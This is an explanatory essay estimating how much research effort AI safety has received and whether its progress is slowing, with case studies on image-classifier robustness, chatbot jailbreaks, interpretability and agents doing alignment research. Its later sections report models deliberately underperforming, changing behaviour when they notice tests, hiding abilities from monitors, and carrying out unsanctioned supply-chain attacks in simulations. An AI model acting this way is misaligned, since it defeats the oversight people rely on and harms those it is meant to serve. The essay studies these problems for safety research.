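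McAleese estimated that the technical field had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. This is slower than Woods and Ace's figures imply, because his fitted curve starts higher, with about 50 people in 2012 instead of five. R depends heavily on the starting point. Growth from Woods and Ace's 150 people in 2022 to McAleese's 600 in 2025 adds about 970 researcher-years, for a total of 1,400. Following McAleese's curve back to 2010 gives about 3,000, half of it from roughly the last three years before his count. If growth has continued at 21%, the year since then has added about 660 researcher-years.

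These totals probably leave out many people. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The count omits researchers who work on safety elsewhere and many Chinese groups. The commenter put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. Overcounting seems more common on the non-technical list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant questions.

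Roger Dearnaley wanted a broader count for *How hard a problem is alignment*, so he included researchers in universities, companies and governments as well as independent ones. He counted anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety in proportion to that time. He then asked several AI models to estimate the total since 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early work on making AI friendly to humans. The lowest estimate was 3,500 to 7,900 researcher-years and the highest was 12,000 to 26,000. The estimates differed mostly because the models scaled up McAleese's numbers by different amounts, and Dearnaley could not find out why. He kept the whole range and added an allowance for research on how neural networks learn.

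| Basis | Period | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and Ace's headcounts | 2012–2022 | 430 |
| The same, extended to McAleese's 2025 headcount | 2012–2025 | 1,400 |
| McAleese's growth curve | 2010–2025 | 3,000 |
| Dearnaley's broader definition | 2001–early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley uses 10,000 as a middle value. His upper limit is nine times what McAleese's curve implies, and its only support is an AI model's guess about how many people the list omits.

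Some subfields are very small. In McAleese's breakdown, the active organisations under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, had eight people in total. Those under "AI control", which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, had eleven. These figures are rough because he gave each organisation only one category. Dearnaley, who has worked on control, wrote that the ideas people were testing there were mostly low-hanging fruit and often seemed to work. Agent foundations is just as small but much older, and Wentworth and other critics would say that its problems are the hard ones. A low headcount is therefore not a good guide to whether a subfield has easy problems left.

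### Money

Funding has grown faster than headcount. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put total spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. In 2025 a single grant-maker committed several times as much. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) said it had committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and training people for the field, according to the charitable funding platform Manifund (2026).

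Coefficient Giving's public database lists 189 grants from its main AI fund in 2025, worth $324.3 million. For 2026 so far, it lists 75 grants worth $240.6 million, so the average grant size has nearly doubled. The database omits some of the largest awards, including one of $160 million announced in July 2026.

The $351 million would come to $585,000 for each of McAleese's 600 technical staff, many of whom work for companies or governments that pay them directly. Some of the money must therefore pay for computing, security, training and work in later years, or for people McAleese did not count, so spending is a poor guide to researcher-years. It does suggest that a researcher-year now comes with more equipment than in 2019.

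The number of applicants has also grown quickly. Dearnaley reports that MATS received 460 applications for its summer 2023 programme and more than 1,220 a year later. He thinks money to train and employ newcomers is scarcer than candidates or mentors, which would mean that a lack of jobs is still keeping the field small.

### Counting papers

Paper counts make the field look much larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify AI safety articles in a large collection of academic publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but the articles made up only about 2% of all AI research. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022.

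ETO's newer figures cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American output. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, roughly a tenth of all AI research, so safety's share would be just under 3%.

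If each of those 56,000 articles took half a researcher-year, they would add up to 28,000 researcher-years in six years, more than Dearnaley's upper limit for the whole history of the field. But ETO found no accepted standard for what belongs in the field, so its staff wrote their own definition and deliberately made it very broad. The resulting clusters include papers on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and attacks that corrupt training data. Much of this work is meant to prevent harm, but few of the researchers were trying to solve the problems that Woods and Ace had in mind.

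A narrower count from 2026 covers papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of that year's conferences still to come.

Headcount on McAleese's curve only tripled between 2019 and 2025, so something else must explain most of this growth. Safety researchers used to publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, and some have probably begun submitting it to conferences. Outsiders have also joined the field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. If researchers with and without such links published at the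 same rate, the field would have about six times as many people as the organisations on such lists employ. The true multiple is probably lower, since the organisations still publish a lot outside conferences and the compilers missed some affiliations.

### Safety work by people outside the field

People were arguing that the field was larger than it looked well before these counts. Around 2020 a rough model estimated the contribution of academics who had never joined it. The model started with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and asked what share of their work would help to align very capable systems:

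relevant share = (share of work on capabilities × part of it that also helps near-term safety × part of near-term safety that helps in the long term) + (share of work on near-term safety × part of it that helps in the long term)

Suppose 95% of academic AI research aims at capabilities and 5% at near-term safety. If 5% of the capabilities work also helps near-term safety, and 10% of all the work that helps near-term safety also helps long-term safety, then just under 1% of academic AI research helps long-term safety. Among 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to about 880 people.

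The model's author then applied an 80% discount, assuming that work aimed at something else is a fifth as useful as focused work. In this example that leaves the equivalent of about 175 people, compared with about 230 technical staff in 2020 on McAleese's curve. The author likewise concluded that, to within an order of magnitude, academics contributed at least as much as the dedicated field. The inputs were guesses, and the author asked readers to substitute their own.

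The discount matters most, and readers disagreed about it. One thought that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value, which in this example would require a discount of about 89%. Another could imagine that not knowing about the larger risk made research 10% to 98% less useful. At 98%, the 880 academics would do as much useful work as 18 dedicated researchers. A reader who brought AI models into hospital radiology clinics gave a reason for a heavy discount, writing that more than 90% of research on explaining models' decisions looks relevant from its title but has very little value for understanding how the models work inside.

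The author also looked for academic results that mattered for alignment, and listed nine from two decades. A critic noted that the same post credited the dedicated field with two more important ones in a single recent year. The author replied that the nine were only examples that came to mind, so the list can't settle how much of the work academia has done. But it suggests that counting people will exaggerate academia's share unless the discount for academics is large.

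Counting outside work puts AI safety further along the curve of diminishing returns. Under the logarithmic law, the marginal return is proportional to 1/R, so adding 3,000 researcher-years of outside work to a field that has spent 3,000 halves the value of the next researcher-year. The effect on pace depends on when the outside work was done. If it grew at the same rate as the dedicated field, R grows by the same proportion as before and the pace is unchanged. If much of it was done earlier, the field is growing more slowly than it seems. For example, a dedicated field that adds 660 researcher-years to 3,000 in a year raises R by 22%. If outside work had already contributed another 3,000 and adds only 200 that year, the rise is 14%.

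A larger R also means that the field's early returns, which the low-hanging-fruit argument relies on, were lower than people had thought. If the same results took twice as many researcher-years, each year achieved half as much. Other problems, such as ageing, also benefit from uncounted work outside their own fields, so a larger R lowers AI safety's rank among causes only if outside work contributes more to AI safety than to the alternatives.

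### A scale of possible difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared diagram of how hard alignment might be. Its horizontal axis has five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. Curves show different groups' beliefs. Anthropic's curve peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible. The diagram is a sketch of opinions rather than the result of a survey, and Olah put no numbers on the axis.

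Dearnaley asked an AI model for rough estimates of the work behind each comparison, taking "steam engine" to mean only the work of making steam engines safe. Other readers take it to mean the work of building the engine, which would raise the estimate.

| Effort | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
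| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| P versus NP, total (a guess) | – | 6,000–60,000 |

Olah's scale puts P versus NP two places beyond steam-engine safety, though it may need no more work than steam-engine safety did. Dearnaley concludes that the scale measures effort only up to Apollo, and that beyond it the scale measures how much a problem depends on new ideas that money and extra staff cannot readily produce.

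The figures for completed projects also depend on what counts as research. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years spent on steam-engine safety. That may be too low, because the estimate assumes 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, and even 500 throughout would make 22,500 person-years. The inventors, physicists and engineers spent only about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, an amount AI safety may already have received. Similarly, about 97% of the work on rocketry came after 1958, when the United States was paying a huge workforce to build and fly spacecraft.

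Dearnaley next asked how far each project had got when it had received as much work as AI safety has now:

| Person-years spent | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: good safety valves, but thermodynamics unfinished | About 1945: German V-2 rockets had flown 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880s: close to done | About 1950: captured V-2s tested in the United States |
| 27,000 | After 1895: almost done, or finished | About 1954: a new American missile had flown 200 miles |

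He thinks alignment is harder than steam-engine safety because few people in AI safety would say they are close to done. He also thinks it is easier than Apollo, since in 1954 only a few enthusiasts were talking about putting people on rockets, while investors today are betting heavily that companies can build AGI and control it. This second comparison is weaker because investors who expect capable systems could be wrong about control or not have thought much about it.

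### What "10% done" would mean

Dearnaley's own guess is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one ignores detailed work that AI systems may soon be able to do. He calls this a gut feeling, though he is fairly sure the figure is not 40%. At his growth rate of 20% a year, cumulative effort will be about two and a half times as large in five years, so he expects alignment to be about 25% done by then, or 50% on the higher estimate. If the field grew by 50% a year instead, cumulative effort would quadruple, and alignment would be 40% or 80% done.

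This calculation treats 10% as a share of the work. If the field has put in 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, the whole problem would take 36,000 to 270,000, or half that if the field is 20% done. But he supports his guess by listing worries about AI that he now considers less serious, which is evidence of progress rather than of work done. Under diminishing returns, the share of progress made is very different from the share of work done. Suppose the logarithmic law holds from the hundredth researcher-year onwards, the field has spent 10,000 researcher-years, and the problem needs 100,000. Then the field has done 10% of the work but made two-thirds of the progress.

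If the field has instead made 10% of the progress, the problem would need a million researcher-years with square-root returns, close to what Apollo took. With logarithmic returns, it would need a 23-digit number of researcher-years, too many to reach by adding people. So if early researchers made the easy discoveries and still made only a tenth of the progress, we should expect an enormous amount of work ahead unless a new approach changes the curve. Dearnaley expects a long final stage of painstaking checks, so his straight-line projection is optimistic even by his own account.

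The reader who objected to comparing researcher-years across centuries also pointed out that researchers now share results faster and can run many alignment experiments cheaply. Dearnaley answered that he had based his 10% mostly on the past five years, so it already reflects modern productivity. That is a fair defence of his projection, but the objection still applies to the comparison with steam engines. If one researcher-year today achieves as much as five did in the nineteenth century, all of steam-engine safety would take only 3,000 to 6,000 modern researcher-years. AI safety has probably had about that many already and is nowhere near finished. Higher productivity is a reason to hope that the remaining work will go faster than it would have in 1850, but it also strengthens the case that alignment is harder than making boilers safe.

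### How far apart the estimates are

Other people's estimates are even less settled. Woods and Ace's guess of tens of thousands of people for several decades could mean 20,000 people for thirty years, or 600,000 researcher-years. The 430 researcher-years up to 2022 are less than 0.1% of that. In an online argument, one participant said that solving even a tenth of the problem in ten years would be too slow if very capable systems arrive long before the rest is done. Another answered that alignment was already 50–70% solved, but later withdrew a main reason for that figure, a claim about deceptive AI systems.

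In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger uses Olah's scale to judge how difficult alignment is. If developers only have to remove bad behaviour that they can detect, he places the problem between trivial and as hard as building the steam engine. He thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even at that difficulty, people would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously. Steam engines exploded and killed people for a long time before engineers made them reasonably safe. A society can survive learning this way with boilers, but perhaps not with AI systems much more capable than people.

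By these estimates, AI safety has had between 1,400 and 27,000 researcher-years of work and needs between 15,000 and 3.7 million in total. With Dearnaley's middle value of 10,000 for the work done, the field has had two-thirds of the effort it needs if AI safety takes as much work as the lowest estimate for steam-engine safety, and about 0.3% if it takes as much as Apollo. The field is therefore most likely to be at an early stage if the problem is enormous. In that case many easy problems should remain, but solving them would bring the field only a little closer to finishing. If the problem is small enough for easy discoveries to make up much of the solution, researchers may already have made many of them.

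## What safety research has changed in AI systems so far

Estimates of how much work AI safety needs vary too widely to show whether the field's easy period is over. Another test is whether safety research improved AI systems quickly at first and slowly later. Image classifiers fit this pattern best. After several unproductive years, they became much harder to fool within about two years, then only a little harder over the next four. Chatbots' defences against misuse improved sharply once companies invested in them, but the later figures are hard to compare. Interpretability researchers scaled up their main method quickly and then found it less useful than they had hoped. The record on misaligned behaviour is too patchy to show a trend.

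### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a tabby cat that a leading model identified correctly with 88% confidence. After a slight change to the pixels, the model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence. This mistake is harmless, but the same weakness could matter a great deal in other applications.

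Developers train an image classifier by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker works in much the same way, but adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the errors, without changing the network. Anyone who can train a classifier can therefore attack it. Carlini says he can find out within two days whether a new defence works, and few other problems in AI safety have such a clear goal and such a good test.

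Researchers have mostly measured progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. In the usual version of the test, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A defence's score is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks introduced in 2020. The public ranking RobustBench also lists AutoAttack scores for older defences, so defences from different years can be compared.

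The scores up to 2023 in the table below come from a copy of that ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. The last score is the record that *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported. No defence from 2022 beat the earlier record.

| Year | Best score under attack | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 points |
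| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 points |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 points |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 points |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 4.2 points |

The best score under attack rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by 9 points from 2020 to 2024. The error rate also took longer to shrink by the same proportion, so the slowdown is not explained by scores having less room to rise as they approach 100%. The share of pictures that the best classifier got wrong under attack fell from 56% to 34% in the first period, fast enough to halve in about three years. It then fell to 25% by 2024, and at that rate it would take almost nine years to halve.

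But the table leaves out a slow start. An ordinary classifier scores 0% on this test. By 2018 researchers had been looking for defences for about five years, and many of their proposals had failed. The 44% score came from adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier while training it and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. The basic idea dates from 2014, but it took several years to become a strong defence. Over the whole period, progress looks more like an S-curve than a fast start followed by a steady slowdown.

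Many researchers also thought they had succeeded when they had not. In Carlini's copy of the ranking, five of the 94 defences score below 10%, and four of those score below 2%. Carlini also shows how he broke a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on ordinary pictures, and its creators' own attack raised this to nearly 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini edited one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack's changes, and accuracy fell to 5%. If experts make such mistakes on a problem with a good test, the number of published successes is poor evidence of progress on problems without one.

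Carlini estimates that the research behind these results amounts to more than nine thousand papers in ten years. If each took half a researcher-year, they would total 4,500 researcher-years, more than McAleese's curve implies for all of technical AI safety up to 2025. Many of those papers probably dealt with other attacks or other kinds of data, so less effort went into this particular test. Even so, researchers have done a great deal of work on a narrow, well-defined problem and have not solved it.

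Recent gains have also needed far more computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many classifiers of different sizes and measured how their scores changed with more data and computing power. The best one scored 74% after training on 300 million artificial images. They estimated that reaching human performance with the same methods would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their record required. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. They concluded that further progress depends on better algorithms and network designs.

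People score only about 90% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered pictures and found that roughly a tenth no longer looked like the objects named in their labels. Their study was small, but it suggests that a score of 75% is closer to the practical limit than it seems. Progress still slowed when measured against a limit of 90%. At the early rate, the gap between the best score and that limit would have halved in about two years, compared with five to six years at the later rate.

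The scores also leave out some progress on ordinary pictures. Defended classifiers make more mistakes than undefended ones when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with the best undefended one, which is 99.5% accurate. The defended ones were 12 percentage points less accurate on average, but the most robust was only 6 points behind, at 93.6%. The 2018 record-holder was 87.1% accurate, so researchers have halved the error rate on ordinary pictures while also improving resistance to attack.

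The 75.3% classifier from 2024 still ranks first in Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026. The comparison includes no newer models, so the lack of a new record may partly mean that researchers have moved on to chatbots. Carlini describes the years after 2020 as a plateau, although the results from 2023 and 2024 are better described as a slow climb. He concedes that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker knows everything about the model and can choose which pixels to alter. He advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving this one.

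### Chatbots and dangerous requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Many also run separate programs that monitor conversations for signs of danger. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks in leading models and records how long the search takes.

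In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. However, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

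The two times measure slightly different things, because the ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required the expert to invent a new attack. The extra time does hinder attackers, but if someone published the new attack before the company blocked it, the next person might need only minutes. The lasting benefit therefore depends on how quickly companies find and fix weaknesses, as well as on how strong the safeguards are at release.

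Other results show that improvement has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave rough times from the institute's work, and The Decoder reported the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026.

| System | Type of request | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
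| One system that Davies described in late 2025 | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same system | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The later rows cover different systems and types of request, so they should not be read as a plateau at five to seven hours. The GPT-5.5 result may even mean that companies now protect against cyberattacks in the way they first protected against biological misuse. OpenAI updated its safeguards after that test, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

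Attackers improve too. Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders made progress. If a team becomes twice as fast in a year, a system that takes it six hours to break now is as hard to break as one that would have taken it twelve hours a year ago. Times could therefore stay flat even as defenders make real progress. They could also rise while safeguards stay the same, if the team runs out of ideas.

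*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of attacking four leading models, tested under the same conditions for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks may still exist, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions one that made GPT-5.6 Sol assist with cyberattacks.

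These results support the idea that a neglected problem can yield large gains at first. The institute's staff attribute the best results to the money and effort that companies put into training, monitoring and fixing known weaknesses. The improvement did not come simply from making models more capable. In the institute's comparison, capability, as measured by a general science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models in resistance to attack. Recent models from companies that invested less have much weaker safeguards, and even the better-defended models can be weak against types of request that received less attention.

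But nobody has published the number of researcher-years behind the fortyfold increase, so it shows fast progress but not a high return on effort. The institute warns that progress can seem rapid or slight depending on which systems and requests people compare. A large relative gain can also be small in absolute terms. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the cost of the expert time needed for an attack rose from about $33 to about $1,400, which a well-funded criminal group could easily pay.

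Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Position*, arguing that the move from image classifiers to chatbots has made problems harder to define, solve and measure. Carlini co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment. A wrong image label is easy to recognise, but people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. An attacker can write almost anything to a chatbot, whereas the CIFAR-10 test limits how far each pixel may change. Human experts still find better attacks on chatbots than automated searches do, so testers cannot be confident that they have found the worst case.

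Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They consider the objection that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress is no sign of failure. Another objection is that refusing to explain how to make explosives may be easier than classifying images, because the right response does not depend on the context. They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, and it is hard to prove that a model will never answer them.

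Much of this disagreement is about what the safeguards are for. If the aim is to stop ordinary criminals, making attacks harder helps even when experts can still succeed. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the worst case matters more, and every system the institute tested would fail by that standard. Carlini argues that the worst case matters even without human attackers, because a model that resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave is unlikely to misbehave by accident.

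Even good safeguards may protect people for only a limited time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove many of its protections, and the institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Its staff argue the delay is still useful because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

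### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, learn little from looking at artificial neurons one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023 many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler patterns called features:

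activity ≈ baseline + (strength of feature 1 × its pattern) + (strength of feature 2 × its pattern) + …

Training penalizes the autoencoder for reproducing the activity inaccurately and for using too many features at once. If the method works, only a few features are active at any moment, and a person can understand each one. A feature might respond to legal language or to a particular city.

Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted about 4,000 features from 512 neurons of a very small language model, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. They could also change the model's behaviour by strengthening a feature. When they strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model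 kept bringing up the bridge.

The features still missed a lot of what the models were doing. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

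A team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task: detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025) reports that detectors based on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, a simpler and older method that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

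The number of features found in interpretability research grew about eight thousandfold in seven months, but the early results were disappointing in their usefulness for safety. The fastest-growing number can therefore be a misleading measure of a young field's progress. Neither measure summarizes the whole field well, since researchers may have learned things about networks from the features that will matter later, and one failed application does not rule out others.

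Linear probes have had some success, though the UK AI Security Institute found that they have limits too. Its staff told models to do badly on purpose, then tried to detect this with probes, which examined the models' internal activity, and with detectors that examined only what the models wrote, including their written reasoning. In small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the other detectors became less accurate as tasks got harder. But when a larger model had to use outside tools to complete a more complicated task, both methods became less accurate.

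Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved further towards directly useful work. Critics worry that people who work this way will give up on understanding intelligence fundamentally, and so will never know in advance whether a system is safe. Defenders reply that most progress comes from engineering, and that imperfect tools could still prevent a catastrophe. This disagreement resembles the dispute over Wentworth's claim that researchers drift towards easy problems, and the autoencoder results do not settle it. Researchers had hoped autoencoders would provide both deep understanding and practical tools, but the method has so far fallen short on both.

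### Misaligned behaviour

Leike reports that fairly simple changes to training made Anthropic's models much better behaved during 2025. This is the clearest claim of rapid progress on misaligned behaviour, but it comes from the company that built the models and covers only six months.

Outside tests from the same period were partly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs that models had deliberately done badly to hide their abilities. It found no case in which a model wrote about such a plan in its reasoning. Other researchers looked for the same thing in models from 2025 and also found nothing. In a few of the institute's tests, however, models noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

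The absence of deliberate failure is hard to credit to safety research, because earlier models may never have tended to hide their abilities. The institute also warns that its monitor could have missed models that hid their abilities without writing about it. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring.

The warning signs have since become stronger. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into an organisation by tampering with software or services it relies on.

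Even a rising rate of such attacks would be hard to interpret, because the rate depends on both how often models attempt an attack and how often they succeed. Suppose an older model completes an attack in 10% of runs and a newer one in 30%. If both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, the older model succeeded in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in three-quarters. The newer model would then be more dangerous but no more inclined to break the rules. But it might instead have made more attempts, and completion rates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

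On 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computers and passing identity checks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought models would probably fail in real conditions. But a 2023 model that was unable to complete an unauthorised action would have looked safe on any test that counted only completed ones.

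It is therefore unclear whether research on misaligned behaviour had fast early gains that then slowed. Anthropic's results suggest quick progress on problems visible in a model's answers, while the simulated attacks suggest that new problems are appearing as models become more capable. A clear answer would require running the same tests on every generation of models from several companies, which no one has done.

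### Why progress is hard to measure

The image-classifier record is unusually easy to interpret because the pictures and the rules of attack have stayed the same. In most other safety work, every new model changes the problem. Suppose a better training method halves the rate of unauthorised actions in any given model. If the next model would otherwise have had three times the rate of the last, the measured rate will rise by half even though the method worked. If the next model would have had half the rate anyway, the measured rate will fall by three-quarters, and the researchers may get credit for the whole fall.

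More capable models give better tools to attackers as well as to safety researchers, and a safeguard may weaken even if no one alters it. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that can converse in a language or code that its less capable monitor does not understand.

Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of many models, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company can report better safety on such tests just by training a larger model. On some other tests, including one of knowledge that could help people make weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

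If a model's safety score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, and models with the same gain in general ability usually improve by 15 points, safety research accounts for only about 5 of the 20 points. If capability improved faster in the early years, safety scores would also have risen faster then, even if safety researchers contributed the same amount every year.

Subtracting every safety improvement that tracks capability can also undercount what safety research has achieved, because the research may make models more capable. Training from human ratings, for example, made chatbots better at following instructions. It is better to compare versions of the same model with and without a safety technique, though this shows what the technique does today and not whether it will work on the next model.

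This objection applies less to the results on jailbreak resistance. In the institute's data, capability explained little of the difference between models, and the largest gains came where companies had made a deliberate effort. The fortyfold increase is therefore better evidence for the value of safety work than a higher score on a test like TruthfulQA would be, even though it is based on only two systems.

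Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has given several reasons why success in AI safety could be hard to observe even with good tests. He contrasts AI safety with car safety, where engineers can crash test cars and learn roughly what would happen on the road. An AI system that can deceive people may pass a test because it is safe or because it has learned to hide its behaviour. If a new training method reduces the number of lies that researchers catch, it may have made the model more honest or taught it when it is likely to get caught.

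A system may also behave well while people can shut it down and differently once they cannot. Researchers cannot safely test this by giving a system real power. They can build simulations, but a capable system may recognise them, and the institute has already seen models behave differently after noticing a test. Good behaviour in simulations is therefore weaker evidence of how a system would behave with real power if it can tell the two apart.

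Karnofsky also pointed out that researchers wanted to study abilities that existing systems did not yet have, much as medical researchers have to learn about people from mice. This has become less of a problem now that models can plan and carry out long tasks. When a model makes unauthorised attacks in a simulation, for example, researchers can study them and try to prevent them. But Karnofsky expected such opportunities to come late, when companies might already be using many copies of similar systems to build more capable ones. He also thought that if AI later goes far beyond human abilities, methods that worked on human-like systems could fail without any visible sign.

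## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

An experiment can vary only the research effort while keeping the model and the tests the same, which isn't possible with the field's historical record. This would be slow and expensive with human researchers, but AI agents can try more than a hundred methods on one problem in two days. Two Anthropic studies ran experiments of this kind with agents in 2026, and in both, the agents made large gains on problems with a clear score.

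### Ten failures and up to two days on each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing what the user wants.

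For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated alignment researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The agent then posted the result to a shared forum and started again.

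The score came from three to five public tests for each failure. For each test, the researchers worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. This measure compares a model with its own untrained version, so it does not simply reflect differences in capability between models, as many safety scores do. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

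Agents were not allowed to train on the tests or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Charts in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give these results:

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best method |
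|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

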